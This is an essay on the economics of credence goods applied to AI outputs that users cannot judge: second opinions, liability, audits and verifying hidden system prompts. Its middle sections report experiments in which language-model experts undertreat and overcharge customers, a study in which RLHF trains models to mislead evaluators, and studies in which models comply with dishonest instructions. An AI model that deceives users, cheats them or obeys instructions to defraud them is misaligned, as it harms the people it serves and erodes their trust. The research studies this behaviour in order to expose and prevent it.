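# Verifying AI outputs that users cannot evaluate themselves

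## What it means to buy work one cannot judge

People now take medical advice, legal drafts, computer code and mathematical proofs from AI systems, and many of them cannot tell whether the work is right, even after they have used it. Since the 1970s, economists have studied the same problem in older trades such as surgery and car repair. They call a good or service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality or necessity even after receiving it. The remedies they have studied include second opinions, random audits and reputation. For AI outputs, another possible remedy is automated verification, in which a program or another model checks the work.

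Suppose a woman finds a lump under her arm and asks a chatbot whether it needs a biopsy. The chatbot replies that the lump is probably a swollen lymph node and that she can wait six weeks. If the lump has shrunk by then, she has still learned little about the quality of the advice, because it would have shrunk even if the answer had been careless. If the chatbot had sent her for a biopsy and the tissue had proved benign, she would not know whether the procedure was a sensible precaution or a waste. Even a bad outcome would not show that the advice was poor, since waiting can be reasonable given what she typed and still end badly.

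*What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, points out that lay users have few independent grounds for checking a recommendation because, unlike clinicians, they haven't learned to weigh competing diagnoses. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how well lay readers judge medical answers on their own. They took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a platform where registered doctors reply, and had a language model answer each one. Four physicians rated 56% of the model's answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. Across three experiments, 300 lay participants then read a mixture of doctors' and AI answers. They guessed the source correctly about half the time, and were roughly as confident when wrong as when right. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the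 doctors' and reported a strong tendency to follow them. The model in that study is long out of date and a current one would make fewer mistakes, but the result concerns how well readers can judge the answers they get.

### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspection before purchase, from experience qualities, which the buyer discovers only afterwards. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good and wine of an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Emons illustrates why in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*. If a mechanic changes brake shoes too early, the new ones work just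 as well as if the old ones had been faulty. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt although it was perfect at the last check-up, so the pain does not prove that the dentist neglected anything.

Users can judge plenty of AI output themselves, either before or after using it. They can read a reworded email before sending it, and they learn whether a recipe works by cooking it. But *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) argues that users of many AI services see the price, the interface and the speed, while the reliability and the harm an error will eventually cause stay partly hidden even after use.

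Looking back on the 1973 paper, Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, identify two conditions that together produce the problem: the buyer lacks the expertise to assess what is needed, and it is cheaper for one seller to provide both the diagnosis and the service. A mechanic who has already taken the engine apart can repair it for less than a rival who must start again, so the buyer tends to stay. The mechanic then both says how much work is needed and earns more from a bigger job. Afterwards, the customer can usually judge whether the repair was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary. Laws that bar doctors from selling drugs deliberately separate the diagnosis from the sale.

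A chatbot determines what a question calls for and supplies it in the same reply. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) observes that a user who relies on a chatbot as her main source of expertise has simply acquired a new expert she cannot evaluate.

Some human sellers exploit buyers who cannot judge their work. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a field experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them (27.8%) recommended some. In another, about 45% of taxi drivers took at least a short detour and 11% inflated the fare in other ways.

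### Three kinds of fraud and two rules

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer use a leaking car cooler to distinguish three ways a seller can cheat. Undertreatment is a service too weak to solve the problem, as when the cooler needs replacing but the mechanic changes only a gasket and the leak returns within days. Overtreatment is replacing the cooler when a new gasket would have fixed the leak. Overcharging is changing the gasket but billing for a new cooler.

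AI providers, the companies that run models and sell access to them, have the same opportunities to cheat. A provider can advertise a strong model and secretly answer with a cheap one, which is undertreatment. Providers charge by the token, a small chunk of text, so they can also raise the bill by padding answers with meaningless tokens. Cao, Wang and colleagues analyse both practices in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*. Providers can also misreport the number of tokens. In an example from *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, "Damascus" may be one token or four, and the user cannot see which the model produced. Overtreatment would be running the most expensive model at length on a question that a small one could answer.

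*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the standard account of what keeps sellers honest. In its model, a customer's car has a major problem with probability *h* and otherwise a minor one. The expensive treatment fixes either problem, but the cheap treatment fixes only the minor one. A working car is worth *v* to the customer, and a broken car is worth nothing. Three of the four combinations of problem and treatment leave the customer with a working car, so the customer can detect only undertreatment, where the seller uses the cheap treatment on a major problem.

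Two rules can restrain the seller. A liability rule requires the seller to provide a service good enough to solve the problem. Under a verifiability rule, the buyer can see which service the seller provided, but not whether it was needed. The old advice to ask a mechanic for the replaced part is an informal version of this rule. "Verifiability" here does not refer to checking whether an answer is correct.

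To illustrate the rules, suppose a gasket costs the mechanic $50 and a cooler $400, one car in five needs the cooler, and a working car is worth $1,000.

Under verifiability alone, the mechanic cannot bill for a cooler he did not fit, so he sells whichever repair has the larger margin. At prices of $100 for the gasket and $550 for the cooler, the margins are $50 and $150, and everybody gets a cooler. Four in five customers did not need one, which wastes $350 each, or $280 averaged over all customers. At $100 and $430, the gasket is more profitable and everybody gets a gasket. The one customer in five who needed a cooler is left without a working car, and the average loss, after the saving on parts, is $130. The mechanic has no reason to lie only when the margins are equal, as they are at $100 and $450. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that sellers will choose equal margins, because customers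 can infer the mechanic's incentive from his prices. The proof assumes that customers are all alike and must accept the repair once the mechanic has made the diagnosis.

If liability is the only safeguard, every car leaves the garage working. The mechanic will not fit a cooler the car doesn't need, because it would cost him $350 and he can bill for one without fitting it. The danger is this false billing. The market price is therefore the same for any repair, so he gains nothing by lying about the part.

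By default, AI users have neither protection. They do not see which model produced a reply, and nobody guarantees that the reply was good enough. A flat monthly subscription looks like the uniform price and removes the motive to overcharge, but without liability, the same economic model implies that the provider earns most by serving the cheapest answer it can. The lump example also casts doubt on the assumption that customers notice undertreatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede in a footnote that medicine differs from car repair here, because leaving a cancerous growth untreated is very different from leaving a benign one untreated. But for some months the two may look the same to the patient, who would then be satisfied in all four cases.

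### Where the comparison with a mechanic strains

The mechanic in these models knows what is wrong with the car. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside experts who differ in ability or skimp on the diagnosis. With AI, incompetence is the obvious concern. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on 1,100 consultation cases, with specialists' annotations of 4,249 possible management steps. Following the advice directly carried a potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are the hardest kind for a patient to notice because advice that leaves out a referral, for example, can look fine on the screen.

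An AI tool can err toward both overtreatment and undertreatment, as a mechanic can, even when no one profits from the errors. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, as the tool's first independent safety evaluation. The researchers gave it 60 written cases under 16 sets of conditions, which produced 960 responses, and compared its advice on urgency with that of three physicians. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the tool overstated the urgency of 65% of the non-urgent situations and understated the urgency of 52% of the true emergencies.

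Training can reward a model for being convincing when it is wrong, because developers commonly adjust models towards answers that human evaluators approve of, and evaluators sometimes approve of wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared this kind of imperfect reward with one based only on correctness, on question answering and programming. The imperfect reward produced models that could persuade evaluators even when wrong. With the correctness reward, evaluators' false approvals rose much less. In question answering, many evaluators chose "unsure", because the model had not been trained to make its explanations convincing. These were 2024 models, but the same effect can occur whenever the reward depends on somebody's impression of quality.

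Of the three causes, only cost-cutting by the provider resembles ordinary fraud. A user who receives a bad answer cannot tell which cause produced it, yet each calls for a different response. A fine may stop a company from swapping in a cheaper model, but it will not by itself make a model recognise a tumour, and a reward for pleasing users could make matters worse.

A model, unlike a dentist, has no money or licence to lose, so a penalty for its errors must fall on a person or company, or else act through training, where developers can lower the reward for wrong answers once somebody has identified them. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) compare holding the developer liable with holding liable a professional, such as a physician, who uses the AI on a client's behalf. Liability gives the professional the right incentive to check the output, and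 gives the developer a reason to invest in accuracy, which users cannot observe. In their model, the professional should be liable only where her checking is critical, and once the technology is accurate enough, it is better to hold the developer liable and dispense with the checking. Greater accuracy can also backfire, because it may lead the professional to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile.

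The woman with the lump has no professional between her and the AI, so the relevant law is product liability. The European Union's revised directive now extends strict liability to software and AI. An injured person doesn't have to prove fault, but someone must still notice that the advice was bad.

### Outputs, processes and suppliers

A doctor who examines the lump is checking an output. A tester who runs the model on a thousand cases with known answers, or inspects how it arrives at its advice, is checking the process. Someone who looks into the company's record of complaints, or its ability to pay damages, is checking the supplier. An output check can settle this woman's case but needs expertise every time. A process check can cover millions of answers, but it gives only an error rate and can't show whether her answer is wrong. A supplier check gives even less direct evidence about the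 lump, though it may be all that a buyer can manage.

Homeowners could not tell a safe electrical installation from a fire hazard. In 1894, insurers' demand for tested products led to Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark, according to *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026), "made a credence good purchasable", a credence good being one whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. Unlike the certification of a toaster design, a model's grade holds only until the company retrains the model, so the paper proposes grading models, sellers and live traffic separately and continuously.

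People who have some success at checking work do not easily go on to judge its supplier. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no outside feedback were less easily persuaded by an assistant's false claims than by true ones, but they kept trusting the assistant that had made the false claims.

### What a checker is worth

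A checker is any person, model or program that decides whether to accept an output. Accepting a wrong output is a false acceptance, and rejecting a right one is a false rejection. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers followed 58.7% of a chatbot's incorrect answers, which is their false acceptance rate. They followed 84.7% of its correct answers, so their false rejection rate was 15.3%.

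These two rates do not determine how useful the checker is. That depends as well on how often the outputs are wrong to begin with. Take a better checker, which accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and give it 1,000 answers:

| Wrong answers among 1,000 | Wrong, caught | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Share wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 18.2% |
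| 100 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 0.2% |

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of answers to real patients' questions unsafe. Going by that range, the middle row is the realistic one for medical chatbots. There the checker cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.4% and raises about one false alarm for every error it catches. In the bottom row it raises twelve. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times the harm of rejecting a right one, the checker in the bottom row prevents 80 units of harm and causes 99, so users would do better without it even if it were free. With these numbers, it breaks even when about 1.2% of answers are wrong. The checker does the most good in the top row, but nearly one in five of the answers it accepts there are still wrong.

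The health workers would do much worse than this checker. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, they would reject 41 of the wrong answers and 138 of the correct ones, and about 7% of the answers they followed would still be wrong.

In an experiment reported in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could delegate decisions to AI systems chosen from a pool of ten, some of them poor. Showing each system's accuracy score but hiding the quality of its data helped people avoid the poor systems and improved results considerably, though the benefit shrank when poor systems filled most of the pool. Another group saw scores for both accuracy and data quality, and its members showed false rejection of good suppliers. They delegated only about 58% of their predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and did around 20% worse than if they had delegated everything.

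The remedies differ in who checks the work and when. A second opinion from another expert is less useful the more often the two experts err on the same cases. A random audit closely examines a sample that the supplier cannot predict, and it deters cheating only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Even then, the buyer may benefit little. In the model in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023), monitoring an expert's disclosures more often generally does not help the client as long as the expert sets the prices. Reputation makes future sales depend on past quality, to the extent that past buyers could perceive it. Automated verification ranges from proof checkers, which test every step against an exact statement of what the output must satisfy (a specification), to AI judges, which only give an opinion.

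## Laboratory markets in which AI is the expert

Fraud in credence goods is hard to measure in real markets, because an outside researcher often knows no more than the customer about what was needed. Experimental economists instead pay people to play a market game. They assign the customers' problems themselves, so they can count every case of undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging. Since 2025 they have also used language models as experts, and sometimes as customers, which lets them compare human and AI sellers under the same rules.

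### The game and its predictions

Four experts and four consumers form a market. Each consumer has either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and does not know which. Solving it is worth 10 points to her. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 points and solves both kinds of problem, while a cheap one costs 2 points and solves only the small kind. Each expert posts a price for each treatment, in whole points from 1 to 11. Consumers see all the prices, then either pick an expert or stay out of the market and keep 1.6 points.

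Once a consumer picks an expert, the expert learns her problem at no cost and without error, then chooses a treatment and which of his two prices to charge. She must accept both choices, and if the treatment fails, she earns nothing and still pays. When every consumer gets the right treatment, the average cost is 4 points and the average gain is 6, so a group can earn at most 24 points per round.

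The standard predictions assume that all players care only about their own money and know this about each other. Without any rules, the expert earns most by giving everyone the cheap treatment and charging the higher price. That treatment solves the consumer's problem half the time, so she can expect 5 points minus the price. She does better than 1.6 only if the price is 3 or lower. Experts still make a point at 3, and competition drives the price down to that level. Each consumer then earns 2 on average, and total income is 12, half the possible amount.

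Under verifiability the expert cannot bill for a treatment he did not give, so the consumer can predict his choice from his markups (each price minus the cost of that treatment). If the expensive treatment has the larger markup, everybody will get it, and its lowest profitable price of 7 leaves the consumer 3 points. If the cheap treatment has the larger markup, everybody will get that one, and at a price of 3 the consumer can expect 2 points. At prices of 3 and 7, both markups are 1 point, so the expert gains nothing by choosing the wrong treatment, and the consumer can expect 5 points (10 minus an average price of 5). Experts who post unequal markups lose their customers, and total income reaches 24.

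Equal markups make honesty credible because, as with the mechanic's gasket and cooler, the expert earns no more by lying. But the expert earns no less by lying either, so the model assumes that an indifferent expert will be honest, an assumption that both people and AI systems turn out to violate.

Under liability, the expert can bill for the expensive treatment even when he provides the cheaper one, so consumers ignore the lower price. With an average cost of 4, competition brings the higher price down to 5, each consumer earns 5, and total income is again 24. Experts always overcharge, but this only moves money between consumers and experts.

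### How people played it

In theory, then, the two rules are equally good. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested this in 2011 with 936 students. They varied four things independently, which gave 16 conditions: liability, verifiability, reputation (whether consumers could recognise experts they had dealt with before) and competition (whether consumers could choose among four experts or were matched with one at random). Each group of eight played for 16 rounds. Experts without customers also received 1.6 points, so the theory predicted no trade under random matching with neither rule.

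The table shows efficiency, defined as the share of the possible gains over staying out that each group achieved.

| | Random expert | Random expert, reputation | Competition | Competition and reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Both rules | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability worked about as predicted. With random matching, it raised the share of consumers who traded from 45% to 82%. Consumers paid more on average with liability, 7.77 points instead of 7.08, but their income doubled.

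Verifiability alone had no measurable effect. Half of the consumers traded, and experts undertreated 60% of those with a big problem, compared with 53% when there was no rule. Undertreatment fell to 36% when verifiability was combined with competition and reputation.

With reputation, 63% of consumers traded in the unregulated market, up from 45%, and overcharging fell from 88% to 62%. But undertreatment, the more damaging fraud, stayed at 56%. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter suggest that being able to recognise sellers may harm consumers by making them too trusting. Competition lowered prices by about two points and increased trade under every rule, but it did not reduce fraud overall.

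Even without rules, 27% of the experts gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, so not all of them were selfish. Verifiability failed partly because experts posted equal markups only about 4% of the time under random matching. They most often chose prices of 6 and 8, which would split the gains evenly if the expert were honest but make the cheap treatment more profitable by two points. When experts did post equal markups, they overtreated in about 40% of the relevant cases.

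Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck explain the overtreatment in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* (2017). At prices of 4 and 8, the expert earns 2 points whichever treatment he provides. If he uses the cheap treatment for a small problem, the consumer earns 6. If he uses the expensive one, she earns 2, the same as he does. An expert who resents earning less than his customer can therefore reduce her earnings to match his at no cost to himself. Equal markups protect consumers from greedy experts but not from envious ones. Liability protects consumers more reliably because it forbids undertreatment whatever the expert's motive, and overtreating would cost him money.

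### Claude as the expert

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, the economist Alexander Erlei ran a single-round version with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from late 2024. He first had the model play all eight participants, in 40 simulated markets for each combination of rule and objective. In the prompt, he told the expert to maximise its own payoff, to care only about fairness between itself and the consumer, or to maximise their total payoff. In a fourth version, he gave it no objective.

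Every AI consumer bought under liability, but none approached an AI expert without it. Their suspicion was mostly justified. With no rules, the expert told to maximise its own payoff always undertreated and overcharged, and the expert with no stated objective also cheated heavily. The fairness and total-payoff prompts made the expert mostly honest, but consumers could not see the prompts and stayed away.

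Experts with benign objectives did not treat consumers honestly under every rule. Under verifiability, the fairness expert undertreated half of the consumers with big problems. The total-payoff expert was honest under verifiability, but under liability it overcharged 92% of the time, because overcharging leaves the total payoff unchanged. Consumers in that market earned 8.64 points as a group, less than the 12 they earned from the openly selfish expert, which had posted a lower price.

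Erlei also ran an all-human market with roughly 300 people in each role. Between 15% and 20% of experts overcharged, and about 30% planned to defraud at least one consumer in some way. When there were no rules, two thirds of consumers risked approaching an expert. Another 600 or so people faced Claude, which Erlei had told to maximise its payoff on behalf of a human owner, and only 44% to 50% of them approached it when there were no rules. Under liability, about 78% of consumers approached the expert, whether it was a human or Claude.

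Efficiency in this study is total income divided by the maximum, so a group that never trades still scores about 0.27. Without rules, the human market reached 0.61 and the human-AI market about 0.38. Under liability, both reached about 0.84, but human experts took about a third of their group's income, while Claude, working only from the instructions, took 62% for its owners. Owners therefore had a reason to use Claude even where it reduced the market's total income.

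One version of Claude had 300 records of human trading in its prompt. Under verifiability, it copied the human habit of posting prices of 4 and 8, which give equal markups, and 67% of consumers approached it, the same share as approached human experts. It then gave all of them the cheap treatment, although the expensive one would have earned it just as much. A consumer who trusted the prices expected 4 points on average but got 1, less than she would have had by staying out. Some of the 2011 students had also violated the assumption that indifferent experts provide the right treatment, but they did so out of envy, whereas Claude erred in the opposite direction, towards undertreatment, with no visible motive.

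### Showing consumers the AI's objective

People offering expert services will usually choose their AI's objective, so Erlei next let human experts delegate their decisions to Claude, and a large majority did. In one treatment, the model's objective was always the expert's own payoff. In another, experts could choose among the four prompts, which raised delegation by 6 to 9 percentage points. The most popular choices were the expert's own payoff and the total payoff, and 20% chose fairness, so a small majority picked an objective that gave some weight to the consumer.

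Some consumers saw the objective before choosing an expert and others did not. These are the results without any rules, with incomes per person:

| Objective | Consumers who approached | Efficiency | Consumer's income | Expert's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert, shown | 80% | 0.74 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert, hidden | 66% | 0.52 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always selfish, shown | 56% | 0.52 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
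| Always selfish, hidden | 70% | 0.51 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Disclosure worked by redirecting customers. The share of consumers choosing a selfish AI fell from 53% to 11%, while the share choosing one that maximised the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%. Where every AI was selfish, disclosure led more consumers to choose human experts who had not delegated (53%, up from 20%) and others to stay out of the market. The efficiency gain under verifiability was similar, from 0.52 to 0.72. Under liability, efficiency was between 0.83 and 0.94 in all four cases, with no significant differences.

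The bottom row shows why experts would not volunteer the information. Experts earned most when their AI was selfish and consumers did not know, and their customers averaged less than the 1.6 points they could have had by staying out of the market. If disclosure is compulsory, experts earn more with the considerate objectives. But the experts in this experiment did not know that consumers might see their choice. Experts who did know could choose differently, or lie.

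Erlei's experts might also be less considerate in other settings. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so lying was profitable. When people reported for themselves, 95% were honest. When they set a machine's goal on a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. The dial let them seek profit without explicitly asking for a lie, as Erlei's menu of objectives also does. More of Erlei's experts held back, which may be because a particular customer would bear the cost.

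In a further study, Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions for human and machine agents. About half of the human agents refused to cheat outright, even though they were paid to follow instructions. The machine agents, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly complied. A dishonest employer who replaces staff with a model therefore loses a check on his own conduct.

### Sixteen rounds with GPT-5.1

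In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for all eight participants in each market. They ran 600 one-round markets, then 15 markets of 16 rounds for each combination of conditions, which gave the agents a chance to learn. Consumers could recognise individual experts in half of the longer markets, while in the other half the labels changed every round.

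In the one-round games under verifiability, the AI consumers responded to how high the prices were and ignored what the markups implied about the expert's behaviour. Experts with the selfish prompt posted average prices of 5 and 9, which are equal markups. A consumer can expect 3 points from such an expert if the expert is honest, but no consumer accepted. Experts with no stated objective posted 4 and 7, which makes the cheaper treatment more profitable for the expert and leaves the consumer an expected 1 point, less than staying out. Every consumer accepted. The selfish experts would have cheated them too, but the consumers could not have known that from the prices.

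Over 16 rounds, experts cut their prices and more consumers entered the market. In the unregulated market with selfish experts, nearly all consumers were buying by the fourth round. Fraud did not fall with prices. Selfish experts undertreated every consumer who had a big problem, and experts without a stated objective did so between 87% and 100% of the time. The 2011 students, playing with competition and no rules, did so 64% to 73% of the time. Undertreatment was below 5% with the fairness prompt and below 7% with the total-payoff prompt. GPT-5.1 thus undertreated either more or less often than the students, depending on one line of the prompt.

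According to the textbook argument, reputation should not matter in such a game. Everyone knows that round 16 is the last, so experts will cheat in it. Consumers expect this whatever happens in round 15, so experts have no reason to behave well then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Erlei and Meub base their prediction on this argument. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had shown, however, that with competition the theory also allows for good treatment in roughly the first nine rounds. When several experts offer equally good terms, a consumer can reward one who treated her well by returning to him, without losing anything herself.

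The AI consumers hardly used this power. In the unregulated market, making experts recognisable reduced intended undertreatment by about 6 percentage points among experts without a stated objective and had no measurable effect on it among selfish experts. Intended overcharging fell by about 2 points in both groups. Fairness-minded experts overtreated about 22 points more when consumers could recognise them.

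Reputation raised consumers' total income over 16 rounds from 103 to 184 points when the experts had no stated objective, but lowered it from 160 to 55 when the experts were selfish. Consumers would have earned 102 points by never visiting an expert. With selfish experts, they could see that a particular expert kept costing them money, but they went back because that expert's prices were low.

The effects of verifiability were just as inconsistent. It had raised efficiency from 13% to 34% for people facing competing experts, but it lowered efficiency from 47% to 9% for GPT-5.1 experts with no stated objective, because they continued to undertreat everyone and the rule only stopped them from overcharging.

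Consumers did best with experts told to maximise the total payoff, but in the unregulated market these experts charged so little that they lost about 60 points per group over the 16 rounds, which no company would keep up. Under verifiability, the fairness prompt was the most profitable of the four, at around 1 point per expert per round, so a seller would have had a commercial reason to choose it under that condition.

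### What the game leaves out

Like the mechanic in the theory, the experts in these markets always know what is wrong, so the game tests their incentives and not their competence. If an honest expert charging 3 and 7 misread one problem in five, in either direction, the consumer's expected income would drop from 5 points to 4, and she would have a one in ten chance of undertreatment. She could no longer treat a failed repair as proof of fraud. She could still learn about the expert's intentions from a disclosed objective, but it would not help her avoid an honest expert who misdiagnoses problems.

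*Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) reports an experiment in which experts differed in diagnostic ability and could pay for an algorithm's help. When experts could build a reputation, the more able ones were significantly less likely than the others to buy this help. A possible motive, based on the paper's theoretical model, is that good experts go without the aid to distinguish themselves from weaker ones who depend on it. Consumers may then miss out on a better diagnosis.

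Players also learn their payoff after each round of the longer games, so anyone who was undertreated finds out. Many users of medical or legal AI do not find out when they have been badly served. In the 2011 experiment's conditions without liability and with random matching, 57% of consumers traded in the round after a successful treatment, compared with 32% after an undertreatment. Reputation achieved little even with such clear feedback, so it is unlikely to do better where bad work stays hidden. Publicly shared ratings might do better, but these games did not test them, because each consumer knew only her own history.

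Liability probably works better in the game than it would outside it. The software removes the option of undertreating, so the 84% efficiency is what a perfectly enforced rule can achieve, with no lawsuits or disputes about the facts. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter point out that a court may be unable to verify whether a treatment worked, since it is hard for a patient to prove that she is still in pain, and that the result often also depends on what the patient did.

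The prompts limit what the AI results can show about default behaviour. Even the version without an objective told the model to find a strategy and, where there was no liability, reminded it that it had no legal obligation to solve anyone's problem, which is close to a hint that it could leave problems unsolved. Running many simulated markets also does little to show how general the findings are, because copies of one model given the same prompt tend to act alike. In Erlei's experiment with human consumers, the selfish Claude's treatment choices did not vary.

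Newer models have surpassed both of these, and the two already differed as consumers, since Claude stayed out of markets that GPT-5.1 entered once prices fell. A stronger model might well read markups correctly, which would make it a better buyer, but it might also be better at cheating. The more durable result is that a short instruction, which the customer never sees, cut the same model's fraud from almost universal to almost none.

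### What would enforce a disclosed objective

The disclosed objective was true in the laboratory because the experimenter displayed it, but a company could display one objective and use another. Erlei expects consumers to dismiss unregulated disclosures, since a selfish seller would make the same announcement as an honest one.

In commercial products, the closest equivalent to his objective line is the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. According to *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing these prompts, developers rarely disclose them and can use them to make an otherwise well-behaved model put engagement ahead of accuracy. Publishing the prompt would help, but users would still need evidence that the published text is the one in use. *Silent Updates* (2026), a review of AI companies' documentation, found no provider with a documented way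 for outsiders to confirm that the model and system prompt being served match those the company evaluated.

Part of this is technically feasible. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's prompt before the agent may act. The system computes a hash of the prompt, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text, and compares it with the hash of an approved version. In the paper's tests, attacks that swapped the prompt failed only 27% of the time with no defence, because the model itself refused, and every time with the check in place.

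Such a check shows only that the text is the approved one, and someone other than the seller has to run it. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signing the records of AI requests and replies, states that its signatures do not rule out hidden prompts, and that if the issuer is dishonest they prove only that the issuer signed. Some verification tools deliberately keep the prompt secret. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to let a customer confirm that the advertised model produced a reply while the provider's system prompt stays private. That would help customers detect the secret use of a cheaper model, but they would learn nothing about the objective.

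*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues that it is generally impossible to tell from a model's outputs which hidden policy produced them. It proposes combining proof of what is running with a tamper-evident log of changes and independent auditors, who would judge whether the actual configuration matches the declared policy. This proposal comes closest to what Erlei's remedy requires, because the auditors could see the prompt without the company having to publish it. A regulator would still have to penalise false declarations, or companies would have little reason to submit to the audit.

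The auditors would have to do more than read the prompt, though. Claude cheated when its prompt contained no objective, and an empty objective would pass any hash check. The fairness prompt produced undertreatment under one rule, and the total-payoff prompt produced overcharging under another. To learn how well a declared objective serves customers, an auditor would have to run the model on cases and count how often it gives the right treatment. That is easy in the game because the experimenter assigned the problems. With real patients or contracts, the auditor would first need someone who can determine what the right treatment was.

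## Mandatory second opinions in medicine

When a patient cannot tell which treatment she needs, the usual advice is to ask another expert. Many patients do so voluntarily, and since 1972 some American insurers have required it before certain operations. A second opinion can correct a bad recommendation, and a doctor who expects the patient to get one may be deterred from making a bad recommendation at all. Much of the dispute about mandatory programmes arises because corrections are counted, but there is no good way to count the bad recommendations that were deterred.

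### Why patients stop checking

Wolinsky (1993), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, examined how customers who gather several opinions discipline sellers who also make the diagnosis. Liu and Moriya (2025), in *Search in Credence Goods Markets*, explain that complete honesty cannot last in his model, however cheap a second visit is. If all patients trust their doctors, none of them seek a second opinion, so a doctor can safely call every problem major.

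Suppose half of all patients have a minor problem and half a major one, and the major treatment costs the patient 4 more than the minor one. Doctors never call a major problem minor, but they tell 40% of the patients with minor problems that they need the major treatment. Out of 100 patients, 70 are told they need the major treatment, and 20 of those 70 have only a minor problem. If one of the 70 visits a second doctor with the same habits, there is a 29% chance that her problem is minor and, if it is, a 60% chance that the second doctor will say so. She therefore has a 17% chance of saving 4, so the visit is worth about 0.69 to her. If doctors exaggerate only 10% of minor problems, the visit is worth about 0.33.

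| Minor problems that doctors call major | Chance that a "major" problem is minor | Chance that the second doctor then says so | Value of the second visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 98% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 9% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 18% | 15% | 82% | 0.50 |
| 40% | 29% | 60% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 44% | 20% | 0.36 |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 0 |

If a visit to a second doctor costs 0.5, patients will check when doctors exaggerate 40% of minor problems but not when they exaggerate 10%. Voluntary checking can therefore reduce overtreatment only to about 18%, the rate at which the visit is just worth its cost. It also fails in the most dishonest markets, because the second doctor would repeat the lie. In this example, the visit is never worth more than about 0.69, however often doctors exaggerate, so a patient who has to pay more than that will never check.

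This supports a mandate, though an expensive one. Suppose an insurer sends every patient with a "major" diagnosis to a second doctor, and that first doctors, expecting this, exaggerate only 2% of minor problems. Out of 100 patients, 51 make a second visit, at a total cost of 25.5, and the visits save them about 4 by catching overtreatment. Without the mandate, first doctors would exaggerate 18% of minor problems, and nine patients in every 100 would each pay 4 too much, a loss of 36. The mandate is therefore worth having, but only because it deters first doctors from overtreating, and 50 of the 51 patients who make the extra visit do need the major treatment.

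In Liu and Moriya's model, doctors can stay honest without mandatory second opinions because patients also care which doctor they get, perhaps because of manner or location. Some patients who keep looking for a more suitable doctor will discover by accident that the first one exaggerated. A patient keeps searching as long as the improvement she expects from one more visit is worth more than the visit costs. Suppose suitability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, patients value it at half its score, and a visit costs 0.04. A patient will then stop at the first doctor who scores at least 0.6, so 60% of patients will not settle for the first one they see. If a booking platform removes the less suitable half of the doctors, patients become slightly pickier, but only 43% of them go on to a second doctor. They get better matches but are less protected against fraud, because a doctor who exaggerates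 is less likely to lose the sale.

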